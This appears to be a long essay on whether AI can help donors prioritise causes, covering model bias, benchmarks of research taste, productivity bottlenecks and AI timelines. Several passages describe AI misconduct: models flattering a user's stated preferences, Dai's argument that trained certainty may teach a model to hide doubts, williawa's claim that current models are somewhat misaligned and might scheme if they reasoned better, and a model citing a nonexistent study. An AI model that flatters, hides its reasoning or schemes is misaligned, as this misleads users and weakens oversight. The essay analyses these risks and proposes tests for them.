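Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI and gets an answer that favours OpenAI. The user can't tell whether the answer is biased or just correct. Cause prioritization has many questions like this, because the options often include slowing down, regulating or campaigning against the companies that make the models. Shulman proposes that people from opposing camps build or audit their own models. If a model that conservatives trust gives an answer they didn't want, and the model that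 progressives use gives the same answer, both groups have more reason to believe it.

In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, Dai argues that training a model to be firmly committed to human values or intentions could penalise honest philosophical doubt. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, and if there are objective moral truths, they might conflict with what people want. A competent reasoner should therefore be unsure whether serving human intentions is right. Dai suggests that a model trained to be sure might come to deny that moral truths exist, or express uncertainty about ethics without applying it to its own values. It might also learn to hide its doubts.

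Dai offers no experiment to support this argument. One reply was that developers could have one system do philosophical research and another follow instructions, so that doubts in the first wouldn't make the second unreliable. It is unclear whether this separation would hold if the second system had to understand and use the first one's conclusions. Either way, a donor has reason to be careful when a model sounds certain about metaethics, because its training may have favoured certainty for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

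### When several models agree

A donor who asks several models may still face some of these problems. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* reports a small, informal experiment in which five models, now long out of date, answered questions from a survey of professional philosophers. All five answered that free will is compatible with determinism, that God doesn't exist, and that what counts as knowledge depends on context, though philosophers are still divided over all three. The models disagreed about eating animals, which matters more to the donor. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o favoured veganism, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured vegetarianism, and Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 accepted eating meat.

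How much agreement is worth depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If n models give estimates that are equally accurate, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, then their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With five models and a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the answer is about 1.2. With 241 models, the number in the survey on existential risk, it is still only 1.25. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and some learn from each other's answers, so a high correlation is plausible.

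A commenter on Dai's 2019 essay proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they kept agreeing with each other and with careful groups of people. Dai answered that they could all fail on a whole class of problems that nobody had thought to test. Agreement would be more convincing if the models had started with very different views. Developers could train one model to give great weight to animals and another to give them none, let both read and argue, and see whether their views converged. If they did, that would be some evidence that the arguments had caused the convergence, though the models might still share other assumptions.

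### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gave a reason for journals to reject AI-written papers even if the arguments are good. Readers have too little time and knowledge to check everything, so they rely on evidence about the evidence, such as who wrote the text. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his view that the same text deserves more attention if an expert wrote it. "Human experts think differently and better than LLMs", he writes, and experts' choice of words reflects knowledge they may not realize they have. He thinks an author who reads a model's draft and agrees with it hasn't put the same thought into it. He doesn't object to every use of AI in writing.

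The effect can be large. Suppose a reader catches 60% of flawed arguments and never rejects a sound one. If 20% of experts' arguments are flawed, about 9% of those that pass the reader's check are flawed. If 60% of a model's arguments are flawed, 37.5% of those that pass are. The same text could therefore deserve less trust if it came from the model than if it came from an expert. But this depends on the two starting rates, which could change. A model whose arguments were flawed only 10% of the time would deserve more trust than the expert.

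Several readers of Daily Nous thought the argument worked better for emails and drafts than for journals. Dale Miller said that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters who wrote it. A commenter called Grumpy Logician disagreed, saying that quality varies widely even in top journals and that the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than the referees. Patrick Lin defended ignoring AI-written arguments in discussions on the grounds that people can produce them faster than anyone can answer them. Another commenter used to assume that a difficult passage would reward the effort of working it out, but couldn't be sure that text from Claude made sense at all.

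Eli Alshanetsky accepted Schwitzgebel's point about expert wording but saw no way to enforce a rule based on it. Editors can't verify who wrote a paper, so they would have to trust authors they already knew or go by whether the prose seemed human. Matthew Braham shared an online test of whether people can recognise AI text. By his account, his colleagues got between 53% and 66% right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Another reader scored 75% while only half paying attention, and objected that the test used short, formulaic hotel reviews.

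Braham also asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be unworthy of attention if an AI had found it, and compared such a proof to a convincing AI solution to the problem of consciousness. But mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about its author. Whether people find it convincing may be the only test of a theory of consciousness, or of an AI's case to a donor for hen welfare, and Schwitzgebel's extra evidence is most useful in such cases.

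### Before acting on an AI's ranking of causes

A funder can test in an afternoon whether a model flatters them. They ask for the same ranking in separate new chats, saying in half of them that the funder admires bed nets and in the other half that the funder cares deeply about farm animals, and repeat this perhaps 20 times because answers vary between runs. If the ranking shifts toward the stated preference, the funder should remove every sign of their own preferences before asking again, or use another model.

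The funder can find out which parts of the work need a human reader by planting known mistakes in copies of the analysis, such as counting twice the 50% chance that hens feel anything, or using "suffering" in two different senses. A model that finds 19 of 20 arithmetical errors but only 8 of 20 changes of meaning can check the spreadsheet, while a philosopher reads the arguments. The funder can also give the model both sound and unsound objections to its ranking. If both kinds change the ranking equally, it depends on which objection the model heard last, whether or not that objection was sound.

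If the ranking affects the interests of AI companies, the funder should compare models from several developers and pay at least one independent person to read the decisive argument. The funder should give little weight to agreement between the models and use their disagreements to find the assumptions that need examining.

None of these tests would catch a model that reasons flawlessly from the belief that creatures without language can't suffer. To find beliefs like that, the funder has to ask the model to list every premise that its ranking needs but that it can't support with evidence or further argument, and to show how the ranking would change without each one. In the running example, the list should include the weight of 0.03, at which nets and the hen campaign come out equal. The funder can then show the list to people with different moral views and rerun the ranking without any premise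 they reject.

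## Which kinds of research would AI make cheap?

People have to spend time testing a model, reading its most important arguments, and doing the parts of a project that AI barely speeds up. As AI gets faster at everything else, this work comes to make up most of the time a project takes.

### The slowest part limits the whole

Suppose a project's tasks take h₁, h₂, …, hₙ hours, AI speeds them up by factors of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and people spend C hours checking the results. The time that remains is

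h₁ / s₁ + h₂ / s₂ + … + hₙ / sₙ + C

The table applies this to a 100-hour project. The hours and speedups are illustrative.

| Task | Hours without AI | Speedup | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Modelling | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Forecasting | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Conceptual analysis | 15 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Value judgement | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 4.4 | 22.5 |

Without checking, the project runs 4.4 times as fast. Ten hours of checking bring the total to 32.5 hours and cut the speedup to 3.1. If AI did the first three tasks instantly, it would save only five more hours, the same as halving the checking time. As long as value judgement and checking take ten hours each, the project can't run more than five times as fast.

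Figures from other fields also show AI speeding up single tasks more than whole projects. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, cite a system that wrote a Wikipedia-style article in eight minutes, which would take a human editor 10 to 40 hours. Yet they estimated that the AI of the time could speed up biomedical research only about twofold. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, collects figures from AI companies and their researchers. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model increased the amount of code its staff added to their projects eightfold, while researchers estimated that their own productivity had increased two to four times. Those estimates are rough, but they suggest that something other than writing code was limiting the work.

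The amount of checking may also grow with the size of the job. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, notes that a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Someone therefore has to check the work at intervals, and a job twice as long needs about twice as many checks. Better systems can go longer between checks, but in Liang's model human effort stays proportional to the size of the job unless the AI can do it alone. Liang assumes this proportionality rather than deriving it from data, and thinks the assumption is most likely to fail if AI systems learn to improve while doing a job.

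The formula treats the hours for each task as fixed, but good planning can make some of those hours unnecessary. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* makes this point about AI research, where an excellent choice of experiments can partly make up for slow ones. In the hen example, if the donor is sure that a hen's suffering deserves a weight below 0.015, nets are the better choice even if every company keeps its pledge, so nobody needs to research how many companies will.

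### The five tasks in order

Three properties largely determine how far the cost of a task should fall: how cheaply people can check the result, how much data there is to learn from, and how far the answer depends on somebody's values. From the largest expected fall to the smallest, the order is probably:

1. Literature review. The sources already exist, and a reader can usually compare a claim with its source in a few minutes. AI still gets enough citations wrong that people have to do this for the claims that matter.
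2. Forecasting. Each resolved question gives developers another outcome to train on, and a system with a good record doesn't need somebody to check every forecast.
3. Modelling. Software can find a broken formula and rerun a model with different inputs, but it can't confirm that the modeller included everything important.
4. Conceptual analysis. AI can supply objections and point out contradictions, but there is no answer key, so an expert has to decide which of them succeed.
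5. Value judgement. A program can suggest a weight for hens in a second, but the donor still has to decide whether to accept it.

The order of the first three is uncertain. Forecasting could come first if the ranking covered only events in the next few months, because AI forecasts already cost much less than human ones. It comes second because donors also need forecasts of rare and distant events, which are harder to check.

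The gap between modelling and conceptual analysis is clearer, though each includes some work that is easy to automate and some that isn't. Liang sorts work by whether it is routine or new and whether a machine can check it. Copying the number of deaths from a trial report is routine and easy to check, so it should become almost free. Deciding whether a single weight is the right way to compare species is new and a machine can't check it, so people have to guide the work and judge the result.

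### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics shows how far the cost of difficult new research can fall when a machine can check the work. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most of them took more than a search for a case that disproves a conjecture. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the help of internal Claude models.

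Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the 372 results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. The model failed on more than nine problems in ten, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full computing cost was about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. That is still cheap for an open problem, but only if picking out the good answers is also cheap.

For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, which a computer can check. One of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out. The paper on it is 199 pages long, but the statement that Lean checked is only nine lines. A mathematician can read those nine lines to confirm they state the right claim and leave checking the proof to the computer.

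Philosophy has no automatic way to check answers. If a model answered 4,000 questions and made real progress on 372 of them, experts would have to read all 4,000 answers to find those 372.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up disciplines at different rates, depending on how well they can remove bottlenecks in checking results, and that formal and theoretical fields will gain most at first. Conceptual analysis is theoretical, but without a way to check its arguments by machine, there is little reason to expect the same early gains as in mathematics.

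Even in mathematics, making proofs easy to produce doesn't make all the other work easy. Aaronson (2026) says in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He expects some uses to appear if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas, though people could also let AI do the work of understanding and applying them.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

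AI has recently become very good at some parts of designing experiments, which people often regard as a matter of judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the best text for training a language model. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI system wrote the code and ran the experiments, so the test measured the choice of experiments, not programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

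Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing a model and the best human expert on each problem needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including pay. GPT-4, from 2023, was 3% as efficient as the experts.

These problems were deliberately easy to check. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the models could see a practice score after each submission. On four of the problems, the researchers also tested an older model, Opus 5, without showing it the practice score or how that score was calculated. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had seen their scores.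 Still, one would expect a drop of about half if much of the model's skill depended on quick feedback.

Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In METR's own tests, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make a small language model train faster, but the gains disappeared when METR measured them again. A donor's AI could make the same mistake by recommending hens over nets because an estimate had risen by 5%, even though repeating the same analysis can change the estimate by 20%.

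The METR tests also show that AI can be cheaper than people for a first attempt without being cheaper for a long project. Given the same budget, agents achieved less than people once the budget passed a threshold, which varied by model but was at most $3,000. METR suggests that agents may find only certain kinds of improvement, so paying for a second run doesn't double the gain. The Decoder points out that the tests left out newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, so the threshold may now be higher. If prioritization research works the same way, AI will cut the cost of a quick look at 100 causes much more than the cost of an exhaustive study of one.

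An earlier METR report, from February to March 2026, found the same contrast more generally. As Cooper and colleagues quote it, agents were "exceptionally strong" on problems where progress is easy to check and many approaches are easy to try, but had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". TasteVal's results show that one kind of judgement has improved a great deal since then, but under exactly the conditions where METR expected agents to be strong.

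### Can AI choose good questions?

Every attempt in TasteVal started from a problem somebody else had chosen. *TastyBench* calls designing experiments and interpreting their results "tactical" taste. Much of cause prioritization instead involves choosing what to study, such as the pain of hens, the honesty of food companies or something nobody has considered yet.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to this. Models picked the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and their picks were compared with experienced researchers' preferences. The best model, Fable 5, matched those preferences 60% of the time. Another researcher would have matched them about 77% of the time, and guessing would have matched them 50% of the time.

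Opus 5 did little better than chance on this test. But it was about as efficient as the best experts on four of TasteVal's problems when it had access to its scores, and in August it had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. So a model can be good at choosing experiments and judging objections without agreeing with researchers about which projects are worth doing.

This doesn't prove that the models' choices were bad. Unlike TasteVal, which compares results, TASTE measures only agreement with people, and researchers may share a preference for fashionable topics. Researchers had also expressed a strong preference on each of the 92 pairs after discussion, so people probably agree less about ordinary proposals. Fable 5 reached 69% agreement when the two proposals answered different questions, a choice closer to the one an altruist faces. With so few pairs, each model's overall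 score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

TasteVal also provides little evidence about whether AI can come up with new questions or methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the AI models' final submissions by originality, and none contained an invented component. But none of the human experts' submissions did either, which may be because the tasks could be solved by combining known methods.

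The TasteVal result probably transfers to choosing which input of an existing cost-effectiveness model to research next. A donor can give the AI the model and ask which study would be most likely to change the ranking, and the answer can be calculated if the model's probabilities are right. The TasteVal result is much weaker evidence that AI could notice that the model compares the wrong causes.

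Good questions may also become harder to find as AI makes them easier to answer. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that AI is using up the supply of fruitful open problems. Tao adds that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. Mathematicians already had thousands of precisely stated problems ready for AI, but people would have to write such a list for cause prioritization before AI could work through it.

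### Cheaper research, more research

When research gets cheaper, people will probably want more of it. Forethought expects abundant AI labour to make some new approaches practical, such as a database that traces the effects of each new finding and shows where a strategy may need rethinking. A donor could then redo the comparison of bed nets, hen welfare and pandemic prevention whenever a food company broke its welfare pledge. Doing this with human researchers alone would be too expensive.

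Suppose a research group does 20 of the 100-hour projects a year. With AI, each project takes 32.5 hours, including checking, so funders ask for 100 projects a year.

| Task | Hours for 20 projects without AI | Hours for 100 projects with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | 800 | 200 |
| Modelling | 400 | 200 |
| Forecasting | 300 | 100 |
| Conceptual analysis | 300 | 750 |
| Value judgement | 200 | 1,000 |
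| Checking the AI's work | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 3,250 |

Each project takes less than a third as much time, but the group works more hours in total than before. It needs fewer people to review literature but more than twice as many hours of conceptual analysis, even though AI has halved the time each project needs for that analysis. A group could therefore have too few philosophers even if it had expected automation to replace them.

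Reusing work would save some of these hours. A donor who has chosen a weight for hens can use it in every comparison involving hens. If ten projects share the same value judgements, the time spent on those judgements falls from ten hours per project to one, and each project takes 23.5 hours instead of 32.5. Donors could save this time without any improvement in AI by using models that keep moral weights separate from the rest of the analysis, as Rethink Priorities' model does. They would still have to revisit the weights if a new argument changed their minds.

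More research isn't automatically more useful. If the donor can make only 20 grants a year, the other 80 projects help only if they improve those grants, for example by comparing more options. Somebody also has to read the reports. Hebenstreit and colleagues interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who all thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be a critical bottleneck.

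### Does human insight add or multiply?

The time formula measures how long people take to complete a given amount of work, not how much a person's understanding improves what AI produces. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two simple models of that effect, using AI safety research as its example.

In the additive model, total research is the sum of what people and AI each produce. If people produce 10 units and AI produces 990, doubling the human contribution raises the total by only 1%. In the multiplicative model, people direct AI the way a supervisor directs graduate students, and total research is human understanding multiplied by AI labour. Doubling human understanding then doubles the total, however much AI labour there is.

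The additive model seems to fit the 372 mathematical results fairly well. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. No expert had to guide the agent through the proof. But the agents could only solve problems that someone had posed to them, and mathematicians had multiplied the value of the AI's work by spending decades finding questions worth answering.

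Philosophical work currently looks more multiplicative. Someone who knew less than Goldstein might have got a much worse article out of Claude. One commenter on the post about the two models reports getting value from language models only on subjects they already almost understand, because a convincing wrong answer often comes before a correct one.

Another reply disputes that human supervisors will stay important for long. It predicts that people will gain more from better ways of overseeing AI in general, such as monitoring its reasoning or having AI systems debate each other, than from becoming expert in each problem themselves. Better oversight would help with every subject at once and, if it worked for conceptual questions, would also cut the checking hours in the time formula. The post's author doubts that these methods will have much effect without progress on the underlying science.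 Nobody has yet shown that they let a donor who knows little philosophy recognise a bad philosophical argument.

Using AI can also make people less effective. METR expects a person who uses AI efficiently to outperform either working alone, but notes a 2025 study in which people did worse with AI than without it. A donor who can't tell which of an AI's criticisms are sound might drop a good grant because the AI cited a study that doesn't exist.

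## Will the tools arrive before the decisions they should inform?

A tool that can work out how much a hen's suffering matters is no use to a donor who gave the money away last year. It helps with a decision only if

C + t + a < D

where C is the date when the tool can do the task well enough, t is the time people spend testing it, a is the time they take to trust and adopt it, and D is the date by which they need the answer.

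Suppose a foundation's board votes on grants in December 2027, and its staff need the analysis by October. A good enough tool appears in April 2027, testing takes three months, and the board takes another six to accept the results. The foundation can't use the tool until January 2028, three months too late. If it had already practised its tests on weaker models and won over the board, it could have used the tool in autumn 2027.

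C differs by task. AI systems already forecast public events a few months ahead about as well as superforecasters do, so a funder who wants such forecasts next year only has to do its own testing. The tools aren't good enough yet for conceptual questions.

GiveWell was keen to use AI, but took 15 months to get from its first experiment with AI critics to a model that catches errors in its spreadsheets, partly because earlier models weren't good enough. Governments can be slow even in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a key US meeting on approving Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

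Better tools don't always shorten these delays. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, Anthropic's human reviewers became the bottleneck. Trust in AI may also lag behind its ability. The philosophy scholars in the study Weinberg described raised their standards as they came to recognise AI's skill.

### Which decisions, and when?

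Funders set grant budgets every year, and some are starting to give away far larger sums. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Dividing the money between the two is a cause prioritization problem. The same amount would fund all the global priorities research centres for about 2,000 years, even at the higher estimate of their combined spending, $12 million a year.

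Governments and companies are writing rules too. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI said it would no longer train its models on the live internet because of "significant risks", according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

Companies are also gradually handing AI research over to AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was. In the work that Claude led, it did most of a task from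 a high-level instruction while people supervised, and none of the work ran entirely without people.

Those ratings come from Anthropic's own model, so 26% is a rough figure, but grading errors alone can't easily explain a rise from under 1% in six months. People directly review very little of what the agents do. Each week, software flags about 100,000 of their transcripts for further checks and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to a human.

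| Decision | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grant budgets | Every year | Under way |
| How to divide the OpenAI foundation's $25 billion | From October 2025 | Under way |
| AI laws, such as California's SB 53 | From September 2025 | Under way |
| Company rules on how to train models | OpenAI's change came in October 2026 | Under way |
| Letting AI lead some AI research | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 | Under way |
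| International norms on autonomous weapons | Now | Under way |
| New agreements on the use of outer space | Around 2027 | Expected |
| Whether to slow or pause frontier AI | No date | Proposed |
| Handing over AI research entirely | 2027 to after 2050 | Conjectured |
| Rights for digital minds | No date | Conjectured |
| Who owns resources in space | No date | Conjectured |

The conjectured decisions may be the hardest to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a world government that uses loyal AI systems, copied without change, to enforce its constitution indefinitely. By contrast, a donor who picks the wrong charity this year can pick another next year, although this won't undo the deaths that the money could have prevented.

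### When will AI be good enough?

Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that scores on LMCA, the main part of their Conceptual Reasoning Index, will start to level off near the ceiling around August 2027. That date is a reasonable guess at C for one narrow skill, rating objections to short texts. They are very uncertain when models will reach the ceiling on their consistency test, ACCoRD.

The index doesn't yet measure whether models can think of good arguments themselves. The LMCA data could help measure this. One model would write a new objection to a text, and another would rate it after seeing the experts' ratings of existing objections. Cooper and colleagues say this produces fairly accurate ratings and hope to add such a measure. Until they do, the trend in the index is weak evidence about when AI could write a good cause prioritization report.

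Forecasts of more general abilities differ by decades. They often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasters define AGI differently, but it generally means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%.

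Todd found that when AI company leaders promise something within six months, it tends to take six to 18 months. If forecasts of several years run late by the same factor, which nobody has tested, the AGI that Hassabis forecasts would arrive between 2028 and 2035.

The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected a much longer wait. Its question set a high bar, requiring an AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, so the overall chance by 2039 is roughly one in five (80% × 25%). The superforecasters'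 median date was 2047.

The panel answered in April and May 2026 and was already too cautious about the near future. One question was about the longest software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability on METR's test. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. This suggests that the panel's dates are too late, though an error about software in 2026 doesn't show that it is wrong about every office job in 2050.

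The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

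Lifland and colleagues' largest single piece of evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They report that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

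These forecasters change their minds quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, he was the most bullish member of the group, yet gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They may be right to update so fast, since AI has been beating most forecasts, but a donor shouldn't build a plan around a date that can move by more than a year in three months.

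Waiting for a clear signal may not work either. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration of AI research may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Almost all the public evidence on this comes from what companies choose to release.

### What if AI research comes first?

AI companies have strong reasons to automate AI research before philosophy. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every serious competitor is trying to automate AI research, and for now values other abilities mainly as ways to raise or earn money. AI might then be able to build much more powerful systems before it can help people decide what to do with those systems.

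Current models fit this pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, but in a separate test, the best model agreed with researchers only 60% of the time about which projects were worth doing. Even choosing projects is much closer to AI research than deciding how to treat a conscious machine is.

Even a short gap could matter. Suppose AI takes over AI research in July 2027 but doesn't give reliable strategic advice until January 2028. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those six months would bring as much progress as a year at the historical rate. At ten times the historical rate, they would bring five years' worth. During that time, people would have to rely mostly on their own judgement to decide which systems to build and how much power to give them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says nobody yet knows whether defensive abilities, including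 forecasting, would keep up with dangerous ones.

williawa argues that developers should not work on conceptual reasoning first, because doing so could bring forward the danger it is meant to help with. In williawa's view, current models are already somewhat misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what their developers want, and poor conceptual reasoning helps stop them from scheming, or secretly working towards those goals. A model that reasons better might therefore become dangerous sooner, leaving people less time to get useful work out of safe ones. The proposal williawa criticises concedes that this is "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but predicts that better reasoning would speed up safety work even more.

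### Philosophy needs no laboratory

Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic about timing because philosophy proceeds mostly by thinking. Nobody needs an experiment to work out the right answer to Newcomb's problem, for instance, in which someone has to choose between boxes that a very reliable predictor filled after guessing the choice. Once there are huge numbers of capable AI systems, philosophy won't have to wait for experiments the way many other fields will.

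MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. If conceptual reasoning lags only because companies haven't tried hard to improve it, it could catch up quickly once they do. Clay and Ontiveros hope their system, Pensatura, will provide philosophical judgement "available quickly enough to inform consequential decisions".

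Philosophy has moved slowly even though it doesn't need laboratories, because it has no known answers to check new work against. A million AI philosophers could produce a vast amount of work overnight, but somebody would still have to decide which of it to believe.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that this extra thinking could also go into finding better ways to check philosophy. If that works, it would shorten t, but it would do less to shorten a, because decision-makers may dislike the conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians could get better advice today by listening to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology. Cause prioritization also depends on facts that nobody can discover by thinking alone, such as whether food companies keep their promises.

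### Why not leave everything to superintelligence?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could soon start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress happens in less than ten years. To illustrate the danger, they imagine history since 1925 happening ten times faster, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours instead of 13 days. People would not think or hold meetings any faster, so they would have much less time for each decision.

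MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why some problems other than alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) can't wait. Some readers might conclude that only alignment is worth working on now, because misaligned superintelligent AI (AI far smarter than any human) would take over and make all other work irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. If AI will soon be far better at discovering drugs, there is little point in spending more on searching for them by hand today. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late.

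Some challenges arise early. For example, a small group could use AI of middling ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. The later, more powerful AI that might have restored the balance would then belong to that group. This is probably the strongest argument here, because it requires only an irreversible result and a gap of a few months between the danger and the solution.

Countries are also setting precedents now. They are forming norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how many they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. A new one might not last through an intelligence explosion if resources in space become worth fighting over, but it would be easier to write good rules now than to replace bad ones later.

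Institutions and the people who lead them both change slowly. New treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much, because governments still have to agree. Politicians and company heads usually serve for years, so whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives may stay there through the most important decisions. They will also rely on what they already know, because an official who first hears about the moral status of AI during the crisis will have little time to learn about it.

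Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, a situation philosophers call a veil of ignorance. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of controlling everything after a race to superintelligence. It might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first fifth of an enormous fortune is worth much more to it than the last fifth. Once one side has won, it has nothing to gain from sharing. The deal is useful only if the winner can't break it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible. They suggest that AI could help enforce them. If so, this opportunity also depends partly on the right tools arriving in time.

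### Moving the deadline

When a tool will be late, people can sometimes postpone the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement, at least for now, not to send probes to settle other star systems, so that people have time to think with the help of superintelligence. A donor can hold back part of a budget for a year, but people who need bed nets now can't wait for the analysis.

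Slowing AI would postpone many decisions at once. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work, so that society and safety research can catch up. Anthropic wants a system that lets several companies and countries check that the others have slowed down too, because a company that stopped alone would mostly lose its lead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the automation figures it reports would probably change if companies agreed to slow down.

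A general slowdown could also delay the useful tools. If C and D both move back by a year, the tool is as late as before. A slowdown helps with timing only if people use the extra months to test tools and train staff, or if it holds back dangerous systems more than advisory ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest making some algorithmic improvements earlier, which would leave fewer for AI to find all at once and might make the fastest period less extreme.

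### A short timeline and a long one

The next table compares two possible futures. In the short timeline, AI becomes good enough at conceptual questions in August 2027, when LMCA may start to level off, and people need a year to test and adopt it. AI takes over AI research in July 2027, a date taken from one of Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations. In the long timeline, progress on conceptual questions stalls, AI isn't good enough until 2034, and adoption takes three years. AI takes over AI research in 2050, the panel's median date for AGI. The adoption times and the 2034 date are invented.

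| Decision | Short timeline: tool ready August 2028 | Long timeline: tool ready 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 grants | Too late | Too late |
| 2027 space agreements | Too late | Too late |
| 2030 grants | In time | Too late |
| Handing over AI research | Too late by 13 months | In time by 13 years |

Fast AI progress helps with decisions whose dates are fixed. A donor choosing between bed nets and hen welfare in 2030 gets much better advice in the short timeline, provided that ordinary charity still works the same way. In the long timeline, the same donor must rely on human researchers and on AI that can search the literature but can't be trusted to reason from it.

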